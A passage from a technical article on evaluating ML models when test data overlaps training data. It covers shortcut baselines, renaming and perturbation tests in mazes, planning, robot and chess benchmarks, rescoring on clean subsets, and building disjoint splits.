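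The 4% figure depends on treating two chains as equivalent if their outputs agree on just 1% of inputs. At a threshold of 95%, accuracy with supposedly no sharing was 84%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to equivalences that the higher threshold missed. But the low threshold also groups two chains together if each occasionally agrees with a third, even if they never agree with each other. It may therefore remove practice on related functions as well as equivalent ones. As with near-duplicate maps, a looser threshold makes the remaining test harder.

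The effect also appeared in ordinary code, when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, to predict the output of short programs. Training helped only a little unless the data included other implementations of the tested functions. Including them raised accuracy substantially, even when the researchers disguised the function names and kept the number of examples the same.

The researchers controlled what the model trained on, so this is better evidence that overlap raises scores than a correlation would be. It doesn't prove that the model copied answers, because practising 7 × 9 also helps a person with 7 × 49.

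### Medical questions that share facts

The medical study from the opening section, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, is a contrary case. Each question comes from a path through a network of medical facts. The model trained on 24,660 questions that needed one to three facts and was tested on 3,675 that needed two to five. The researchers deliberately let the two sets share single facts. They measured overlap as the longest run of consecutive facts that a test question shared with any training question.

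Accuracy did not rise with overlap, but only about 37 questions (1.0%) share a run of three facts with the training data. The model answered about 29 of them correctly (78.4%), compared with 82.0% of the questions with no shared facts. One more correct answer would have raised the 78.4% to about 81%. The standard error is nearly 7 points, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit from overlap.

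The groups also differ in question length, because a question with two facts can't share a run of three with a training question. Three shared facts make up all of a three-fact question but only 60% of a five-fact one. The evaluator should therefore compare questions of the same length, or measure overlap as a share of the solution.

"No overlap" also refers only to the 24,660 questions. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model scored 65% on the test before this training, so it already contained a good deal of medical knowledge. The result is good evidence that facts shared between the new training data and the test didn't drive the high score, but not that the model was combining facts it had never been trained on.

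### Leakage or the skill itself?

Researchers disagree about whether a test is compromised when the training data contain all its steps. Dziri and colleagues interpret their results as showing that a model can appear to reason by matching familiar pieces. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination of steps is new only if its overall effect is new.

The opposing view is that combining known steps is the ability under test. If a model gets 7 × 49 wrong because it never learned 7 × 9, we can't tell from the error whether it can combine steps. Knowing the steps is often far from enough to solve the whole problem. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations did not reliably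 help with sequences. On the hardest task, which required merging results from separate branches, models that were nearly perfect at the individual steps had almost zero accuracy on longer problems.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, describe combining steps as a new skill. After a model had learned string functions f and g, reinforcement learning taught it to apply unseen combinations g(f(x)), and then chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-word training on the same data did not teach it to do this. If knowing the individual functions had been enough to get the answers, both methods should have worked.

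The model in that study had ordinary pretraining data, which nobody could search in full. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, therefore used a small symbolic task for which they knew the whole distribution of the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, their model solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It did so by merging basic steps into larger ones it could reuse.

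But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts only if earlier training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

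Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model has to work out how to combine the steps or is told. In the string tasks, the question lists the functions in order, so the model only has to carry them out. Yin and Wang (2025) show how much this can matter in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, where they trained models on short fragments of longer chains and tested them on whole chains. The models calculated individual values accurately but almost never found the right order of steps unless the prompt contained worked examples, which used the same order as the answer.

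In Countdown the model has to choose the steps itself, so success on a new pattern is more impressive. Park and colleagues removed A/B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from training, and the model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns. Before training, it could write such expressions, but very rarely for the right puzzles.

### Saying what is new

Both sides are right, but about different claims. A test of whether a model can combine steps may share individual steps with the training data, but sharing a chain of steps is a flaw. Evaluators should therefore state what the training data were allowed to contain and what had to be new in the test. Recent studies differ in what overlap they allow.

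*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains its initial model on all 441 ordered pairs of 21 string functions, then uses chains of four or five functions. It keeps all orderings of the same functions together, in either the training set or the test set. The model has already seen every neighbouring pair in a test chain, so success shows that it can build longer chains, but not that it can join two functions it has never seen together. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) has a stricter control, in which an operation appears in training on its own but never in a chain.

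| Study | What training may contain | What must be new |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | every step | the combination |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | every pair of functions | the set of functions in a longer chain, in any order |
| *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* | the operation on its own | any chain that includes it |
| Park and colleagues | other arithmetic patterns | one pattern and its extensions |
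| Pruthi and colleagues | the same functions in other chains | the chain's overall effect |

A test problem can also require a new strategy. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has matched training and test sets for harder versions of a familiar maths problem, combinations of separately learned methods, and problems that need a different approach. The trained models improved notably on the harder versions, much less on the combinations, and little or not at all on the problems that needed a new approach. An average over all three would have hidden these differences.

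The evaluator should break down the test score by overlap within the chosen level. For problems like 7 × 49, the evaluator could report the accuracy and number of problems separately for solutions whose deepest familiar subgraph has depth 1, 2 or 3. If accuracy rises with depth, the evaluator has to adjust for difficulty before attributing the rise to overlap. If accuracy stays flat, the evaluator can use the group sizes to estimate how large an effect the test could have missed.

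## Checking for shortcuts that survive deduplication

The right-or-down rule from the opening section still works after deduplication removes every test maze that shares a map, a route or a chain of steps with the training data. The rule relies on the goal always being in the same corner, and the maze generator puts it there in every training and test maze. Deduplication compares one test maze with one training maze at a time, so it won't reveal this shared feature as a problem.

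Shortcuts can also distort a score more than copies do. Copies raise the score only on the overlapping part of the test, which the evaluator can exclude. A shortcut may work on every test maze, leaving no unaffected part to score. The evaluator then needs something the benchmark doesn't supply, such as a solver with known weaknesses or a version of the test on which the shortcut fails.

### Scoring solvers that cannot plan

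A score is evidence of planning only if a program that doesn't plan would get a lower one. One such program takes a shortest route to the goal as if there were no obstacles. In the larger FrozenLake maps that Neuhaus and colleagues generated, each cell other than the start and goal is a hole with probability 0.1. A route of four moves crosses three cells between start and goal, and all three are clear with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. A route of nine moves crosses eight such cells and is clear about 43% of the time.

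With uniformly placed starts and goals, this walker should solve about 64% of maps from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10, and about 44% of those with d∞ ≥ 6. (Discarding unsolvable maps would raise both figures slightly.)

Another weak program copies the moves from a training map whose goal is the same number of rows and columns from the start as the test map's goal. If the training set includes every such combination up to five rows and five columns, this program should solve about 54% of the larger maps. It can't solve any with d∞ ≥ 6, because no stored route goes that far.

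The table sets these calculated rates beside three of the models from the earlier discussion of map size. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Larger maps, any distance | Larger maps, d∞ ≥ 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 54 | 0 |
| Walker that ignores holes | 64 | 44 |
| Coordinates, answer only | 60 | 7 |
| Grid, with grid + description reasoning | 59 | 41 |
| Coordinates, with coordinate + description reasoning | 92 | 83 |

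The grid model seemed to pass the distance control, but its 41% is no better than the walker's expected score. It may well have avoided holes and failed for other reasons, but the score alone doesn't show this. The answer-only model looks more like the copier, with a fair score at familiar distances and a score near zero beyond them.

The last model is clearly doing more than the walker. Even if it solved every long-distance map that the walker solves, it must also have solved at least (83 − 44)/(100 − 44), or 70%, of those the walker fails. An evaluator who has the maps can measure this directly by running the walker and scoring the model only on maps where the walker falls into a hole. A program that steps around holes but never backs up would be a stricter baseline. It could solve up to about nine in ten of the standard test maps, because that many have a shortest route that never moves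 away from the goal.

Some weak solvers receive only part of the input. The walker, for example, gets no information about the holes. A program given the walls but not the goal will rarely succeed if goals are placed at random, but if the goal is always in the same corner, the program will do as well as it would with the full input. The right-or-down rule is a program of this kind, and self-driving research has a similar baseline that plans without sensor data. Training a full-size model on the reduced input is also useful, because a hand-written program tests only for shortcuts that the evaluator has already thought of.

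### Changing a setting that a real method would ignore

A weak solver can show that a shortcut exists, but not that the model uses it. To find out, the evaluator has to change the test problems so that the shortcut no longer works, then test the model again.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran such a check on two published maze solvers. DT-Net applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and PI-Net solves for a state that its block leaves unchanged, so both can run for longer on larger mazes. Earlier researchers had suggested that such networks learn a general algorithm, and the results on maze size support this. Both networks were trained only on 9 × 9 mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size tested, up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes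 and declined above 59 × 59.

However, the training mazes all shared two features. The start was always a dead end, with only one open neighbour, and there were no loops, so each maze had exactly one route. The mazes in earlier tests had both features too and differed only in size.

Accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net when the start no longer had to be a dead end. The more open neighbours the start had, the lower the accuracy, and extra repetitions did not help. The share of failures stayed fairly steady as the mazes grew. Accuracy also fell sharply for both networks when the mazes contained loops.

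Knutson and colleagues found a likely reason for the failures on loops. *Dead-end filling* is a simple method that blocks any cell with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and goal, and repeats this until no such cell is left. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. In the example maze from the opening section, it leaves this:

```
S . # #
# . # #
# . . .
# # . G
```

The four cells in the bottom right form a loop, so neither way into G is a dead end and both stay open. The result contains more than one route and would count as wrong. The researchers compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of them, including mazes that dead-end filling gets wrong.

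DT-Net seems to have learned something close to a real algorithm that is correct for the kind of maze in its training data, so its failure on loops doesn't mean that it had merely memorised mazes. Its failure on open starts is harder to explain this way, because dead-end filling works wherever the start is. If the claim is only about mazes without loops, the loop test is irrelevant, but the start test is still evidence against the network. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which settings shouldn't affect whether the claimed method works.

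The researchers trained new copies of DT-Net, and of a simpler relative of PI-Net, on 9 × 9 mazes that sometimes had loops. Even a very small number of loops greatly raised accuracy across the full range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. But as the number of loops grew, the networks got worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. An average over all the test mazes would hide that loss, so each kind of difference between training and test mazes needs its own score.

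### Changing names and formats

If a model's score depends on the names of the objects in a planning problem, it is using information that a planner wouldn't need.

PlanGPT's Visitall problems name each cell by its coordinates, so loc-x1-y2 is the cell in column 1 and row 2. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* reports that giving the cells random names instead reduced the share of problems solved from 93.8% to zero. The files still listed which cells were connected, so they contained everything needed to find a plan. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks and the block names carry no information, renaming made almost no difference (99.55% before and 99.36% after). The researchers tried only one random renaming for each kind of object, but the drop in Visitall is too large to attribute to an unlucky choice of names.

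An evaluator who removed only the duplicated Visitall problems would still have reported a score of about 91%, all of which depended on the names.

Cells with neighbouring coordinates really are neighbours in these grids, so using the coordinates is reasonable if every future problem follows the same convention. But the model's score doesn't support a claim that it plans from the listed facts. When the researchers trained PlanGPT with random names on their own Visitall problems, it learned to plan from the facts to some extent. With a program blocking illegal moves, it solved 67% of problems at new sizes within the training range, but only 2% of larger ones.

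Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used new names in both training and testing. After discarding duplicates, they fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on problems from ten planning domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains and for none of 500 problems from two other domains. Its plans for the new domains used correct syntax and seldom broke the rules for individual actions, but they often repeated loops of actions or continued without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned to write legal actions without learning to choose ones that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

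To see what the model relied on, the researchers trained one version on problems with meaningless symbols, chosen anew for each problem, and another on plans without timestamps and brackets. Average success fell to 71.4% for the first and 72.2% for the second. They conclude that the model was highly sensitive to surface form, but the results for individual domains are more uneven than the averages suggest.

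| Test domains | Original | Meaningless symbols | Compact plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% |
| Average of the other eight | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Average of all ten | 82.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% |

Most of each drop comes from one domain. Without Maintenance, meaningless symbols lower the average by only about 2 points. The Blocksworld figures may also reflect unstable training, because the original model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three passes through the data. With one training run per version, it's hard to say how much of the fall to 4% came from the format. The version with meaningless symbols also followed a different training schedule, which introduced the new names gradually. The model's complete failure on new domains is much better evidence that its skill was narrow, though the researchers note that a larger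 model or more varied training might do better.

The best-known renaming test is Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces its vocabulary with unrelated words, so picking up a block might be called "attack". In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 53% of the renamed ones. Earlier language models had solved almost none of the renamed problems. These results are not evidence that the models of late 2026 have a similar gap.

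### Robots that repeat the training motion

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Models tested on it take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score well by repeating a motion from training, even if no test scene is an exact copy of a training scene.

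Zhou and colleagues built a version of the benchmark that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. They tested models that scored above 90% on the original. The collapse to 0.0% reported in their abstract happened mainly when objects moved or the task changed. The table gives average success rates in percent for the first four kinds of change.

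| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 | HABILIS Brain 0 | RageVLA | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's appearance | 93 | 96 | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| Wording | 97 | 96 | 93 | 93 | 73 |
| Positions | 0 | 21 | 18 | 59 | 58 |
| Task | 0 | 1 | 21 | 52 | 57 |

Zhou and colleagues tested two robot models, OpenVLA and π0.5. The other columns come from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), Singh and Kanjilal's *RageVLA* (2026), and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

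The high scores in the top two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. As Singh and Kanjilal point out, changing an object's appearance or rewording the instruction leaves the layout and task unchanged, so a model that replays its training motion will still succeed. Zhou and colleagues found signs of such replay. A model told to pick up the salad dressing made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and when a can of alphabet soup stood in the dressing's place. The reasoning model does worse than π0.5 in the top two rows and far better in the bottom two. Their overall averages, 62% and 53%, greatly understate the difference in what they can do.

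Singh and Kanjilal ran a more direct check on their own model, which receives a list of object positions as well as the camera images. They changed the list so that each object had another object's position, and left the images unchanged. In the original layouts, where replaying a motion would work best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model's movements depended on the positions it received. Removing the list did not reduce success in those layouts, because the other inputs were enough. An evaluator who only deleted inputs might therefore have concluded that the model ignored the list.

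### Why LIBERO-Plus scores are higher

Models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the benchmark, which varies the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reported 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for an improved version of it. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 79.5% and *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 80.0%, both without training on the altered scenes. The *RoboSeed* model scored 96.75% on the original LIBERO.

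LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus test different things, so a score of 0% on one and 80% on the other a year later doesn't show that robot models improved by that much. In LIBERO-PRO, swapping objects or changing the task requires the arm to move differently. Most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus alter the scene's appearance or reword the instruction, and the motion that worked in training still works.

Of the 10,030 test scenes used by Ma and colleagues, 6,955 (69%) vary only the camera, wording, lighting, background or noise. A model could in principle pass all of these by recognising the task and replaying the right motion. Their model solved 85% of these scenes and 70% of the rest, which vary the starting pose or the layout. So it did more than replay motions, but replay could account for a large part of its 80% overall success rate.

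The same model can look robust on one test and fragile on another. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, so π0.5 scored about 86%. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time when objects were moved and 1% of the time when tasks were changed.

LIBERO-Plus is still a useful test, because a model has to cope with new lighting and camera angles before anyone can use it outside the laboratory. OpenVLA succeeded in only 0.8% of scenes with a changed camera angle, although the required motion was the same. But LIBERO-Plus mainly tests whether a model can recognise a familiar situation, so moving the objects is a better test of whether it can work out a new motion.

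Training on altered scenes can also help with some changes but not others. When Wei and colleagues trained their model on LIBERO-Plus's own training data, its average success rate rose only from 79.5% to 82.3%. Success with new camera angles rose from 69% to 95%, but success with new starting poses fell from 49% to 42%.

### When the changed test is simply harder

The main objection to all these tests is that a lower score on a changed problem doesn't show whether the change removed a shortcut or made the problem harder. For example, long meaningless names are difficult to keep track of, and a moved object may be awkward to grasp.

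The usual reply is to give both versions to a solver known to be correct, or to a person. The search method from the opening section, which marks cells by their distance from the start, handles loops and open starts unchanged. The researchers who renamed PlanGPT's cells note that classical planning programs would be unaffected, though they don't report running one. Running the solver anyway takes little effort and also catches mistakes in the renaming.

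Robot tasks have no such solver, but another system's success can show that they are possible. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-6 Astra on 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes with moved objects or changed tasks. The agent succeeded in 99–100% of episodes in six of the eight groups, and in 97% and 90% in the other two, which contain the longest tasks. These results show that most of the changed tasks are possible, but not that they are as easy as the originals, because the agent had notes from earlier practice on the same families of tasks.

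Some test episodes are impossible to complete. LIBERO-PRO has an extra set of scenes in which the target object is moved by up to 35 cm. Singh and Kanjilal found that at the largest distance, half the episodes were impossible for any model. In one direction, the object started beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other, the basket was off the table in four tasks and a fifth wouldn't load. Leaving out the impossible episodes raised their model's success rate in the first direction from 44.5% to 83%. π0.5 still scored zero, so the impossible episodes don't explain its failure there.

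Singh and Kanjilal also found a fault that may affect the changed-task results. The software that usually runs the benchmark takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The model therefore receives the old instruction but is marked on the new task, so it would fail even if it followed the instruction perfectly. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which giving π0.5 the right instruction raised its success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%. They couldn't establish which published scores have this problem. The zero scores for moved objects are more reliable evidence, because the instruction is still correct when only the positions change.

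Even if a correct solver does equally well on both versions, the changed one may be harder for a model to learn or read. One way to test this is to compare the model's results on the changed version with its results on unchanged problems that are clearly more difficult. DT-Net solved every 99 × 99 maze in its test set but failed on 28% of 9 × 9 mazes once the start could have several neighbours. The small mazes have far fewer cells and much shorter routes, so ordinary difficulty can't explain the failures.

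An evaluator can also make a second change that is just as unfamiliar to the model but leaves the suspected shortcut intact. For PlanGPT, this could mean mirroring the coordinates in the names, so that on a grid five cells wide loc-x1-y2 becomes loc-x5-y2. Every cell outside the middle column would get a different name, but neighbouring cells would still have neighbouring coordinates. If the model solved the mirrored problems and failed only when the names were scrambled, the loss of the coordinates would be the cause. If it failed on both, it might have memorised particular cells, or it might be unable to handle any change of names.

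## Rescoring after overlapping test items are removed

Once an evaluator knows which test problems overlap with the training data, the easiest way to estimate how much they inflate the score is to recalculate it without them. The model has already answered the remaining problems, called the *clean subset*, so this requires no retraining or new test data.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) defines the *estimated performance gain* as the full score minus the clean score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test mazes overlap with the training data, and a model solves 90% of those and 60% of the other 600. Its full score is 72% and its clean score is 60%, so the estimated gain is 12 points. The inflation formula in the opening section gives the same result (0.4 × 30 = 12).

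Singh and colleagues searched the training text of seven language models for problems from 13 benchmarks. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain from overlap was about 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They point out that such comparisons are only correlational, so the overlap may not be why the model did better on the overlapping problems.

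The estimate also depends on the threshold for a match. At a low threshold, an incidental phrase such as "a mosaic with chips of" can put an unseen maths problem in the overlapping group, which makes the gain look smaller. Singh and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the difference statistically clearest for each model and benchmark. This is a good way to find overlap that matters, but it can exaggerate the gain because it selects the most striking of many possible splits. It may also select the split that best separates easy problems from hard ones.

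### Overlapping problems are often easier

The most common mistake is to attribute the whole gap to overlap. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) plausibly explains this by noting that easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. The same is true of mazes, where short routes and open maps recur most often.

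Here are the same 1,000 mazes divided by route length:

| Route length | Overlapping mazes | Solved | Clean mazes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 320 | 95% | 120 | 90% |
| Long | 80 | 70% | 480 | 52.5% |
| All | 400 | 90% | 600 | 60% |

Four fifths of the overlapping mazes are short and four fifths of the clean ones are long. The gap is only 5 points for short mazes and 17.5 for long ones. To compare the groups fairly, the evaluator can weight both by the mix of lengths in the whole test, which is 44% short and 56% long:

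- overlapping: 0.44 × 95 + 0.56 × 70 = 81%
- clean: 0.44 × 90 + 0.56 × 52.5 = 69%

The adjusted gap is 12 points instead of 30. The other 18 points come from the difference in route lengths.

The estimate of inflation falls even further, to about 3 points. If the model had solved the overlapping mazes at the same rate as clean mazes of the same length, it would have scored 69% on the full test instead of 72%. Subtracting the clean score from the full score gives 12 points, which overstates the effect because most of the overlapping mazes are short, and the model solves nearly all short mazes anyway. The adjusted gap is also 12 points, but that is a coincidence.

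Route length may not be the only difference, so the evaluator should also compare the number of holes and detours. A measure of difficulty mustn't depend on the tested model's answers, because overlap may have improved them. Braun proposes measuring an item's difficulty by the share of reference models that solve it, using only models that can't have seen the benchmark. The evaluator then compares groups with the same spread of difficulty. Braun recommends reporting both the raw and the matched figures.

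A simpler check is to make the same comparison with a model too small to memorise much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, warns that the clean subset may not come from the same distribution as the full test. If the clean problems were easier, they could hide the effect of memorisation. But in that paper, removing overlapping items changed the scores of small models about as much as those of large ones, which suggests that memorisation did not cause the changes. The check is imperfect because small models may also gain a little from overlap, though Singh and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more.

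### When few clean items are left

In the maze example, the clean score has a standard error of 2 points. With 30 clean mazes instead of 600, it would be 9 points.

Singh and colleagues judge whether a gain is more than chance by calculating

z = (full score − clean score) / (σ/√N),

where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full test. For the 12-point difference in the maze example, z is 6.5, far above the usual cut-off of about 2. With only 30 clean mazes, the same difference would give a z of 1.5. The formula is slightly cautious, because the clean items also count towards the full score and the two scores tend to vary together.

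Adjusting for difficulty divides the data further. In the maze example, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.5 to 3.4 points after adjustment, mainly because only 80 long mazes overlap. The adjusted gap could plausibly be anything from 5 to 19 points.

Some benchmarks have too few clean or too few overlapping items to give a useful result, so *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) leaves out estimates for them. The GPT-3 researchers dropped several language-modelling benchmarks altogether because almost all of the text was in the training data.

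### Two chess studies

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained models on positions from 10 million online chess games. The models learned to predict how the chess program Stockfish would rate each legal move, then played the move with the highest predicted rating, without searching ahead. The test games came from a different month, but 14.7% of the test boards were also in the largest training set. Most of these were early positions, which recur because many players use the same openings.

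The researchers deliberately kept these boards, because removing them would have skewed the test towards later positions. That skew could raise or lower a model's score. Several opening moves are often about equally good, so a model may disagree with Stockfish more often in openings. Removing them could therefore raise the model's score even if it had memorised some of them. An evaluator can keep such boards in the main test and also report a second score without them.

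Their best evidence against memorisation comes from 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a board in the training data. The largest model solved 95.4% of them. Even if it solved every overlapping puzzle, it still solved about 95.3% of the others, since (0.954 − 0.0133)/0.9867 ≈ 0.953.

Ruoss and colleagues also note that nearly every new game soon reaches boards absent from training. They had removed duplicate boards from the training data, so even common openings appeared only a handful of times. The large models also did not overfit, which would have made their predictions better on training boards than on test boards. These points make it very unlikely that the model played well by recalling whole boards, though it could still have relied on patterns shared by many similar boards.

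Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, directly report scores with overlapping test items removed. Their models read a list of moves and have to give the exact position after each one. An answer counts as correct only if it gets all 64 squares, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights and two move counters right. The test set has 699,713 positions from 10,000 human games. Only five of those games were complete copies of training games, but 17.24% of the move sequences leading to a test position also began some training game. If the move counters are ignored, 22.52% of the test positions had appeared in training.

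| Largest version of each model | All positions | New move sequences | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The last column is the stricter test. The same moves always lead to the same position, so a new position must also have a new move sequence. But a new move sequence can still lead to a familiar position if players make the moves in a different order, as they did in 36,961 cases.

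Removing the overlapping test items lowers the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 points. The full scores are so high that the drop could hardly have been larger. Even if every error fell on a new move sequence, the error rate on new sequences would be at most about 0.07%. The overlapping positions are also probably easier, because they mostly come early in the game, when the model has few moves to track. Adjusting for this would further reduce the estimated inflation of the scores.

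Positions from one game aren't independent, because a model that misplaces a piece may get many later positions wrong too. Walker and Lyons therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole games. The transformer's interval on the full test, 99.92% to 99.99%, is about seven times as wide as it would be if the positions were independent. Intervals for a maze test with several start–goal pairs on each map need to be calculated in the same way, by resampling whole maps.

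### Copies that the search missed

A clean subset may still contain kinds of overlap that the evaluator did not search for. If the evaluator removed only the exact copies from the random 3 × 3 test maps discussed earlier, about half of the remaining maps would still be rotated or mirrored copies of training maps.

Reworded questions cause the same problem. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four language models on 100 questions from a maths benchmark. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewordings that were not in the training data. A model that trains on a reworded test question may well gain in the same way, and a search for exact wording would leave that question in the clean subset.

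Training on some test questions can also help with the rest. In a separate experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained small models on 60 questions from a set of 120. For one model, the score on original wordings minus the score on rewordings was about 2 points higher than for a version trained on similar arithmetic. This effect was no larger on the 60 training questions than on the other 60, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed it. The effect was small, and the result for a second model was unclear. Still, the score on the items left after removal can be inflated, which is one reason retraining without the overlapping items is a stronger test.

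### Kinds of position that never occur in training

An unseen chess position can still look much like thousands of training positions. Walker and Lyons therefore also tested their models on games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. Every move in these games also occurs somewhere in the training data, but the positions look very different from those in human games. When the random games had the same lengths as the human ones, accuracy was still high, between 96.60% and 99.03%, but the error rate was at least about 30 times that on human games. The clean scores did not reflect this difference.

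At their natural length, which averages nearly five times that of the human games, accuracy was only 61% to 81%. These scores reflect both unfamiliar positions and length extrapolation. The lowest-scoring model, Gated DeltaNet, got 87% of positions right when errors on the move counters were ignored, so much of its error came from counting.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, went further by removing whole kinds of board from Ruoss and colleagues' training data. They removed every board where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million boards. They then trained a model to predict Stockfish's best move and tested it on the missing kinds of board and on other unusual positions.

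| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90% | 2% |

The model had learned rules for moving pieces that apply well beyond its training boards. The quality of its moves seems to have fallen much more, but agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure when many moves are good. A player with three queens may have dozens of winning moves, and a shuffled starting position allows many reasonable openings.

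Puzzles avoid this problem because each step usually has only one good move. The model solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of those with the missing kinds of board. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

Performance drops more in whole games. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related program that can play the variant. On a public chess site, however, its ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human players also rely on memorised openings, which are of little use in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in both games.

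## Building a disjoint split and retraining on it

Training on some test items can improve a model's answers to the others, so a clean score doesn't show how well the model would have done without training on any of them. The direct way to find out is to make a *disjoint split*, in which the training and test sets share none of the content in question, and train a new model on it.

### Keeping linked instances together

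The evaluator first links every pair of instances that must not be split between training and test. For mazes, these might be instances on the same map, or on maps closer to each other than the near-duplicate threshold. Instances that are linked, directly or through other instances, form a group, and the evaluator assigns each whole group to either training or test.

*Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (Araz, Lizarraga and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without groups. Each record in the data names one song and another that reuses part of it, and one song can belong to many records. For example, about 2,000 songs in the collection reuse the drum break from "Amen, Brother" by the Winstons. When Araz and colleagues divided the records at random, 54% of the songs in the test set also appeared in the training data or the validation data (the part researchers use to choose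 between versions of a model).

Groups vary in size, and each may contain mostly one type of instance, which makes the split hard to balance. A simple method is to assign the groups from largest to smallest, putting each on the side that is furthest below its targets for the total number of instances and the number of each type. For mazes, the types could be defined by grid size, route length and wall density.

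Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, balanced their groups by hand. They used nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets of recorded drives used to train models to map the road from sensor data. In the original splits, 85.5% of nuScenes test samples and 41.9% of Argoverse 2 test samples lay within 5 m of a training sample. They divided the cities into regions so that each set had a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. For nuScenes, they also checked that weather and time of day were evenly spread across the sets. The overlap fell to 1.1% for nuScenes and zero for Argoverse 2.

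The remaining 1.1% lies along the borders between regions. An evaluator can remove it by leaving a buffer strip along each border and excluding instances in that strip from both sets. The buffer has to allow for the whole answer as well as the starting point. If an evaluator cuts one large grid map in two, a 20-move training route that starts beside the border can run deep into the test region. In the driving data, the results hardly changed when Lilja and colleagues filtered out the samples near the borders.

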